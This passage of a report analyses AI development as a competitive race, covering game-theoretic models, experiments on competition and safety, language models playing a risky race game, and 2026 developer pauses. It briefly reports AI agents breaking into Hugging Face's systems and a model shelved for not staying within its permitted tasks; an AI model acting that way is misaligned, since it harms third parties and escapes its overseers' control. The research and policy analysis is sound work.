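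| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

If the unit is ten years, a hazard of 0.6 allows less than a year of secrecy, and a hazard of 0.8 allows about three and a half years. Outside evaluators with access to a firm's internal systems could shorten the delay and make pacing possible at lower hazards. They could not guarantee pacing, because in this version of the model, racing together from a level start is a Nash equilibrium at any delay and any hazard. A firm that slows down while its rival races doesn't lower the frontier. The model also assumes that a system is harmless until release, which leaves out accidents inside the firm.

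In the 2013 model, teams could take greater risks when they knew each other's capabilities, which seems to support the opposite advice. But capability in that model is a matter of luck, and each team chooses its safety level only once. A team that learns a rival's capability therefore learns how close the race is, but can't use the information to discourage cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability reflects a firm's past choices, so rivals who see it can tell whether the firm has kept its promise while there is still time to respond.

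The danger also depends on how much a small lead is worth. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness about capabilities raised the danger only when a small lead gave a large advantage. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn just 22% more for an advance of 0.1, so they have less reason to take risks when the race is close.

Openness might have made the race for the atomic bomb less dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how uncertainty about Germany's progress led the American project to favour speed, even though the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known Germany would fail. Openness would have revealed that the two sides were far apart, but openness would have been more dangerous if they had been a few weeks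 apart and neither could respond to the other.

### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits for a firm that is behind, so that firm can race safely. A competitor that is behind is more dangerous if it can deploy a risky version of the technology before the leader finishes. This can happen in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where states gain knowledge at uncertain speeds.

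They compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level have little reason to take a shortcut if someone may catch them cheating. A runner who is far behind gives up, while one who is only somewhat behind may be able to win, but only by cheating. So when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk to both falls if the laggard catches up. Until then, the leader may also take more risks to finish before the laggard deploys something worse.

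In the 2013 model, by contrast, evenly matched teams are the most dangerous because they can't wait and learn. A rival that can wait has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version. As in the 2013 model, greater hostility never lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states may respond by deploying versions they would otherwise have avoided. In the example of the two countries, at *q* = 0.35 they can trust each other and hold back, so there is no danger. If safety research lowers *q* to 0.25, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, both race, and the chance of disaster is 44%. If it lowers *q* to 0.05, they still race, but the chance falls to about 10%. Stafford and colleagues likewise find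 that once a technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk. Hostile rivals reach that point sooner, because they were already willing to deploy dangerous versions.

Safety research can encourage racing if it makes reckless development less deadly, but it encourages restraint if it lets firms develop more without danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lowering the hazard from 0.8 to 0.4 makes pacing impossible. But raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, so that safety advances faster, lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing becomes easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety.

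### More competitors and fewer precautions

Restraint also depends on how many competitors there are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, they spend more of it on speed, and the system that wins is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects artificial general intelligence to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. For the two countries, if there is a single shared *q* of 0.4 and a disaster is worth −2, racing against a racing rival is worth −0.38 and staying out is worth −0.56.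 The country therefore races, although both outcomes are far worse than the 0.7 from joint restraint.

This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on development and asking governments to regulate the whole industry. They would gain from a rule that also slowed their rivals. The model doesn't prove that this is their motive, since an established company might also want rules that keep newcomers out.

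Limiting each firm's computing power always delays the technology in this model, but it doesn't always make it safer. Extra resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because the firms put some of them into safety, but they increase the risk when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit by committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too.

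### An illustration with three companies

Gan models a race between three companies that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to reach that point, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule limiting the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable, reaching it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

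These figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts of how long either path would take. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would go that fast. The model produces the 69 months and the 6% from those inputs and several others.

The difference comes from how much a company demands in return for waiting. An extra month gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard over the whole period. A racing company accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by at least

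*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the first part is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the company demands a fall of about 8.3 percentage points. A common rule would delay everyone equally and leave the odds of winning unchanged. The danger to all three companies would also count, so a fall of 0.25 points would be enough.

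| | Share of computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Companies can finish on 0.06% because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so after 69 months they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start. If investors stopped paying for new chips during the delay, the slow path would take even longer. The figures for different numbers of companies assume that adding a company doesn't by itself add danger. If each one brings its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

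Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what binding all three achieves. More safety work also has a limited effect. If every company raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, they respond by racing harder, and the risk falls to 54%. For the same reason, Gan doubts that the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would slow a race.

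The benefit of a common rule depends heavily on the initial danger. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule would lower it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Because several inputs are guesses, the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

### Rivals who doubt the danger

The risk of disaster restrains competitors only if they believe it is large enough. A country that puts *q* at 5% expects 0.95 from racing alone and 0.7 from joint restraint, so it races even if its rival holds back. It also races if its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race if they think the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and in the 2013 model, a team that expects its AI to work without precautions has no reason to take any. Such doubts are common; in surveys Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%.

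A race can start even if only one country doubts the danger. Suppose *q* is really 0.35, and one country knows this while the other believes it is 0.05. The doubter races. The worried country would then get 0.26 by holding back and 0.30 by racing, so it races too, and the chance of disaster is 58%. A race can also start when neither country doubts the danger. A worried country needs to be at least 42% sure that its rival will hold back, so it will race if it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival is a doubter.

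If the doubters are right, racing leaves both countries only slightly worse off. At a *q* of 0.05, each gets 0.63 if both race and 0.70 if both show restraint. The losses are serious if the doubters are wrong, and none of these models can be used to determine who is right. If evidence such as an accident convinced both countries that *q* was 0.35 rather than 0.20, their prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Each country would still have to convince the other that it had raised its estimate.

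Competition may also favor firms whose leaders think the danger is small, because those firms will put more into speed and are more likely to end up ahead. The leaders who most need to be convinced of the danger may then be the ones whose firms have gained the most from their doubt.

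## What experiments and field studies of competition have found

In the race models, competitors cut safety whenever the payoffs make it worthwhile. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless, or may never work out the payoffs. To learn how competition affects them, researchers have to compare people who have rivals with similar people who have fewer or none, and record who gets hurt. Doing both at once is hard. Experimenters can assign rivals at random but can't let anyone come to serious harm, so serious harm has to be studied in real industries, where nobody assigns rivals at random.

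### Whether having a rival makes people behave worse

Adam Smith thought markets civilise people, while Karl Marx expected markets to make them dishonest. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave inconclusive results.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much findings on that subject depend on the experiment's design. They asked research teams around the world to each propose an online experiment with two versions, one with competition and one without. They randomly picked 50 of the 95 proposals and ran the 45 whose teams delivered the software. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 90 versions, about 400 to each experiment.

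The teams decided for themselves what to count as competition and as moral behaviour.

- In one experiment, people solved puzzles, reported their own scores and earned 10p for each answer they claimed. In the competitive version, they also earned 70p for reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured how much people exaggerated.
- In another, people moved sliders to the middle of a line, and in the competitive version the best of 25 players won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.
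- In a third, groups of four turned words into numbers, with symbolic medals for the best players in the competitive version. Each player could then pay a little to raise or lower the others' earnings.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was a Cohen's *d* of −0.086 (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If both groups follow bell curves, a *d* of −0.086 means that a random competitor behaves worse than a random non-competitor 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

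The experiments' results differed by much more than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of designs. Seven of the 45 experiments gave at least suggestive evidence (*p* below 0.05) that competition made behaviour worse, two that it made behaviour better, and 36 gave neither. Even with a very large sample, a single experiment could easily have found an effect anywhere from −0.415 to 0.246.

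In 26 of the designs, bad behaviour could help someone win, as it could in the puzzle contest. It couldn't in the other 19, such as the slider contest, which ended before anyone decided about the donation. If competition corrupts people mainly by rewarding bad behaviour, the effect should be larger in the first group. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups, but with so few designs they could have missed one.

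Even the small average is somewhat uncertain. The half of the designs that other teams had rated highest showed no clear effect. In four experiments, people may have dropped out of the two versions at different rates, and without those four the average shrinks to −0.066. The participants also competed online against strangers and may not have cared much about beating them.

None of them could go out of business either, so these experiments can detect an incentive effect or a change in people's attitudes, but not a selection effect.

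### A race between safe and unsafe development

The model in *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and colleagues, resembles cutting safety to win a technology race more closely than exaggerating a puzzle score does. Two teams race through a series of rounds towards a large prize. A safe team advances one step each round and pays for its precautions. An unsafe team saves that cost and advances *s* steps, but it risks a setback in which it loses all its winnings. The risk is *p* for a team that is unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for a team that is unsafe in only some.

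Some teams always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Teams tend to imitate those that earn more, so successful strategies spread, as they did in Skyrms's populations, without any team having to calculate which strategy is best.

When the prize is large and close, it far outweighs any earnings along the way. Two safe teams finish together and share the prize, as do two unsafe teams, which finish *s* times as fast. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize. The table gives expected winnings for *s* = 1.5 in prizes per unit of time, where one unit is the time a safe team needs to finish.

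| Risk *p* | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Stag hunt |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%, but safe teams need a higher risk than that to spread. If half the teams are safe, a safe team averages 0.25 and an unsafe one averages 1.125(1 − *p*), so safe teams earn more only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%.

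Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, yet the population tends to become unsafe. *To regulate or not* calls this the dilemma zone and recommends safety rules only there. Below 33%, it advises letting teams take risks, because speed brings the prize sooner. That advice is based only on what the teams themselves win and lose, so it wouldn't apply if a setback also hurt people outside the race.

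Adding teams expands the dilemma zone, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. If the prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more, always being unsafe is a poor strategy unless setbacks are unlikely and inspectors rarely catch unsafe teams. In that case, some teams may even be more careful than is good for the teams as a group.

### People who played the race for money

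In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game online. Each person played a company competing for technological supremacy.

- In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step of length 1 and an unsafe step of length 1.5.
- Two safe players earned 1 unit each in that round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
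- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.
- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.
- A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was their share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk.

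The following payoffs apply to players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so there is no trap. The other two games are stag hunts that require very different amounts of trust. Someone choosing between these two plans should be safe only if they think there is at least a 68% chance that their rival will be safe too in the 60% game, or at least a 3% chance in the 90% game.

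People should therefore have been much more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, they made the unsafe choice 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% of the time at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison, which means they published their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data. They had also preregistered the hypothesis that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict their unsafe choices, but it didn't.

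Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and its members made the unsafe choice 64.0% of the time. The lower risk may explain this rate, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players in the 10% group and only 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. After the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference in unsafe choices between the groups was no longer clear.

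The players could also change their choices during the race, which may have weakened the effect of the maximum risk. Suppose the maximum is 90% and your rival is always safe. If you make one unsafe choice in a nine-round race, you finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback. You can expect about 99 units instead of 59. Against a rival who is always unsafe, you do better by losing. If you start with one safe choice and are unsafe after that, you finish half a step behind, face no risk and keep 16.6 units, compared with an expected 6.8 if you match your rival from the start.

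The main findings came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not specify in advance. Players tended to follow their rivals. If a player's rival had been unsafe in one round, the odds that the player would be unsafe in the next were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

This pattern is plausible, but its size depends on the analysis. One version allowed for each pair's general tendency towards unsafe choices. In that version, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe choice fell from 0.64 to 0.28 among players who had just chosen safely, and it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.057). This may understate the effect, because players were paired at random and the two players in a pair may have become similar partly by reacting to each other.

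The evidence that people took more risks when they fell behind, the finding in the paper's title, is weaker. It applies to rounds after both players had been safe. It was barely statistically significant in an analysis that included players' first choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in one that left them out (*p* = 0.113). After a player had been unsafe, leaders were estimated to be more likely than laggards to be unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that assumes a lead has the same effect in all rounds, leaders were also slightly more likely to be unsafe, though this too could be chance.

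It is hard to tell how having a lead affects risk-taking, partly because unsafe choices put people ahead. A player who likes taking risks will often be leading, so leaders can look reckless even if having a lead makes people more careful. To isolate the effect of a lead, an experimenter could give randomly chosen players a head start.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused their unsafe choices. Someone racing alone against a clock might have made just as many, since unsafe steps were faster and paid more. Participants also endangered only themselves, whereas most worries about technology races centre on the decision to endanger others.

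### How language models play the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the rest were smaller models from OpenAI and Google. Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Sonnet 5 at 22% and Opus 5 at 33%.

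Some models responded to the maximum risk much more strongly than people did. The table shows the percentage of unsafe choices for people, excluding the first round, and for five of the models.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
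| 90% | 56.4 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. These choices give the best joint payoff for two identical players who each stick to one choice. GPT-5.4 nano has nearly the same average as people but plays differently. Pham and colleagues classified the opening rounds of all the games using eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every Opus 5 game fitted one of two. More than half of GPT-5.4 nano's games fitted none.

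The models also differed in what predicted their choices. Pham and colleagues predicted each choice from five facts about the race, such as who was ahead. The rival's last choice carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5 nano, for which the gap between the players carried the most weight.

When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, unsafe choices rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, appetite for risk had almost no connection with unsafe play. A company that used such a model to make real decisions could make it far more cautious or far more reckless by changing a few words in its instructions.

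It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game with a different story. The seven main models may have understood the game better, but sensible-looking choices don't prove that they did.

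El and Zou trained their models to win customers and then looked for deception. Pham and colleagues only told theirs the rules, so their results describe how existing models play a race but don't show what years of competition between developers would select for.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

Private garages often carry out legally required exhaust tests. The driver pays for the test and wants to pass. The people who breathe the exhaust want dirty cars to fail, but they aren't the garage's customers.

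In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used data from 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages to study whether garages with more competitors are more lenient. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

The second result suggests how competition could have this effect. Suppose a strict garage fails 10% of its customers each year, and half of those never return. If it attracts no new customers, it will lose about 40% of its business in ten years. Its owner may become more lenient to prevent this, which would be an incentive effect. If the owner refuses, lenient garages will do a growing share of the tests, which is selection. Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when garages can't compete on price, because leniency is then one of the few ways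 left to attract customers.

Competitors were not randomly assigned to these garages. Garages may cluster where people drive newer cars, which are more likely to pass an honest test. Such clustering is a weaker explanation for why garages lost customers whose cars they had failed, though some of those drivers may have left because they were annoyed.

Separate evidence suggests that testers manipulate results. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of cars dropped suddenly at the legal limit, where honest readings should change smoothly. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners could have repaired some of them, but it is suspicious that so many passed so quickly. This makes lenient testing a more believable explanation for the high pass rates, but it doesn't show that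 competition causes the leniency.

### Scientists who rush to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at protein crystals. They deposit the structures in the Protein Data Bank, a shared collection founded in 1971, which provides objective quality measures for each one. Other scientists then build on these structures.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to study whether competition to publish first lowers the quality of research. In their model, a scientist who keeps working on a structure improves it but risks being second. An important protein attracts more scientists, so the risk is higher and each stops sooner. The model therefore predicts that the structures of the most important proteins will be the most rushed and have the lowest quality.

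This pressure depends as much on the penalty for coming second as on the number of rivals. Suppose one more month of work would add 2% to a paper's value, and coming second would reduce its value by a fifth. The extra month is worthwhile if the chance that a rival publishes during it is below about 10%. If coming second made the paper worthless, that threshold would fall to about 2%.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that when scientific teams race to be first with a result, the winners get more attention, but the losers are only 2.6% less likely to publish. The penalty for losing is much smaller than in patent races where the slower firm may earn nothing.

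Hill and Stein measured expected competition by how promising each structure looked before anyone had solved it. This is better than counting the teams that eventually published, because scientists respond to the rivals they expect, including some who later give up. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster, with lower-quality results.

Important proteins might also be harder to study, which would lower quality even without a race. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. In this group, the links between a structure's promise, the speed of the work and its quality were weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those links should have been about as strong as in the other group. The two groups may have differed in their equipment or in how they chose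 proteins, but the comparison still makes competition a much more convincing cause.

Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, or roughly $30 million to $180 million a year if spread evenly over about fifty years. Much of that cost falls on later scientists, who have to redo the work or manage with a worse structure.

The newsletter writer Matt Clancy concludes from the comparison group that important work doesn't have to be rushed if researchers have different incentives.

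### Where competition helped

Competition improved behaviour in a few of the 45 experiments that Huber and colleagues ran, with strong evidence in one and weaker evidence in another. With that many experiments, a single weak result could be luck, but the designs differed so much that competition probably improves behaviour in some settings.

Evidence on innovation is also mixed. Fernández Domingos and Han cite research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that found an "inverted-U" relation between competition and innovation, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls.

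The protein races also had benefits, because they directed effort towards the structures that mattered most and made them available sooner. A rough structure this year may be worth more to someone designing a drug than an excellent one in three years. The $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion covers the cost of repairing poor structures, so a full account would also subtract the value of having them early.

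Like the bakers who cut their prices, the lenient garages gave their customers what they wanted. But their leniency harmed other people, such as neighbours with asthma. Competition made the service better for drivers by weakening the part that protected everyone else. A garage that competed on shorter queues or lower prices would not have caused this harm.

### How far the results can be compared

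Only one of the five studies assigned competition at random.

| Study | What varied | Who bears the harm | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Whether people competed, at random | Charities, other players or the experimenters | *d* = −0.086 |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The maximum risk of a setback | The player | 56% unsafe at both of the higher risks |
| Pham and colleagues | The model playing, and the maximum risk | Nobody outside the game | 17% to 83% unsafe |
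| Bennett and colleagues | The number of competing garages | People who breathe the exhaust | Higher pass rates with more competitors |
| Hill and Stein | Expected competition, with a less competitive group for comparison | Scientists who use the structures | $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in repairs |

The study by Huber and colleagues is the best evidence that competition by itself can change behaviour, but it found the smallest effect. The garage and protein studies are the best evidence of harm to outsiders, though other differences between places or projects could explain part of their results. The protein study is the stronger of the two because Hill and Stein had a comparison group.

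Two estimates from the race game suggest that one reckless competitor could have more influence than the mere knowledge that competitors exist. A standard conversion turns the 2.4-fold odds into a *d* of about 0.48, more than five times the average that Huber and colleagues found. The weaker estimate, from the analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, converts to about 0.16. Neither figure estimates the effect of competition itself.

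Competition could also have a small average effect in a short experiment and a large one in an industry. A garage owner faces the same temptation with every car, sees customers leave and may eventually have to close, while a participant in an online game makes a few choices for a few pounds. But the difference could also arise because researchers tend to study misconduct where they already suspect it, in which case car inspections may be a poor guide to competition in general. Fishing quotas, which changed how much a boat gains by racing, provide evidence from another industry.

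The garages may not be in a multipolar trap, since their owners may not care about clean air. Structural biologists fit the definition better, because most scientists presumably want to do good work and would take longer over it if their rivals did too.

None of the five studies both varies whether people have rivals and includes a danger that everyone shares. An experimenter could do both by changing only two rules of the race game. First, some players would race against a rival and others against a clock, with the same rewards for speed. Second, a setback would wipe out the earnings of both players in a pair, or of a bystander. If the players with rivals still took more risks, competition would be the cause.

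## Whether AI developers are in a race, and what it has done to safety

People who say that a race is making AI less safe are usually making three separate claims: that developers believe they are racing, that rivalry has lowered their precautions, and that they would have been more careful without rivals. Developers clearly believe they are racing. The evidence on their precautions is mixed, because the same companies have also paused work even though this put them at some disadvantage. The third claim is the hardest to establish, because a company that shortens its safety tests may fear losing to a rival or may have other reasons, and it is hard to tell which.

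### What developers say about the race

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter stating that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By late September, more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. A month before the letter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that AI development was like a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal", Quartz reported.

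Politicians also describe AI as a race between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the United States start a project to build artificial general intelligence, similar to the wartime atomic bomb programme. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He argues that almost nothing except money and physical resources limits either race.

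Such statements can benefit the people who make them. A company that warns about China may get lighter regulation, and one that says it can't stop alone has an excuse for continuing. The letter is better evidence than most such statements because its signatories asked the US government to help create ways of slowing their own industry.

It is less clear that this is a technology race in the strict sense, because several companies have done well at once so far. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.3 trillion, although its rivals were selling similar products. A small lead would matter far more if it could grow until nobody could catch up. Many developers think this could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

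### Signs that rivalry has lowered precautions

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check its newest models for dangers, when it had once given them months. People familiar with the tests blamed the pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. Both explanations could be true. But one person who had tested an earlier model, GPT-4, said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, and automation doesn't help much with problems that nobody has thought to test for.

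The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it follows for models that could cause severe harm. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't add much to the overall risk.

A sensible argument for this clause is that a refusal by OpenAI's model protects few people if anyone can already get help with a dangerous weapon from a rival's model. A country uses the same reasoning when it keeps racing because its rival has already created the danger. The clause can't start a decline in safeguards by itself, because OpenAI may act only after somebody else has. But if every developer adopted a similar clause, a single careless company could lower standards across the industry.

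Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the revised policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest of the three cases because the rule itself depends on where competitors stand, though it shows only what Anthropic has allowed itself to do.

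Amodei (2026) has since called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology could bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely, though only the first of these reasons concerns rivals. In October, Anthropic's lawyers warned investors of a commercial risk in the document a company must file before selling shares. They wrote that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches.

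### Pauses that cost something

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or stopped training them several times in 2026, so competition has left leading developers some room for caution.

| When | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Its Mythos model |
| Summer | OpenAI | Training of its latest models, for about two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some of its riskier training, for several weeks |
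| September | OpenAI | More training of its most capable models |
| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise says that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its permitted tasks in internal tests. But *AI #196*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November. Its customers therefore waited less than two months for a newer model.

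Anthropic's latest delay will last at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Google, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. A company deciding on a delay of this length therefore probably worries more about its American rivals than about China. Google did not slow its releases to match, and brought out four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November.

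Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The company also released improved models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and its share price rose about 7% on the day it publicised the delay. The blogger still believes some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

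Companies may also have other reasons to wait. A company that can't serve more customers loses less by postponing a new product. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Moving staff is harder to explain as publicity, because people moved to safety work can't also be making the next model more capable. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical employees from work such as training models to safety and related work, and is transferring more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

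The pauses show that these companies have some room to slow down despite competition. They are weaker evidence that this room is enough, because OpenAI's pauses came in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A developer that pauses after an accident has learned from it, but people who worry about a race mostly fear one too large to learn from. Anthropic's delay of its next model is more encouraging because the company says no safety or security incident prompted it.

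### Calls to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI research later. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers should slow the growth of AI's abilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents working as a group, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them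 about controlling stronger ones, but that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps:

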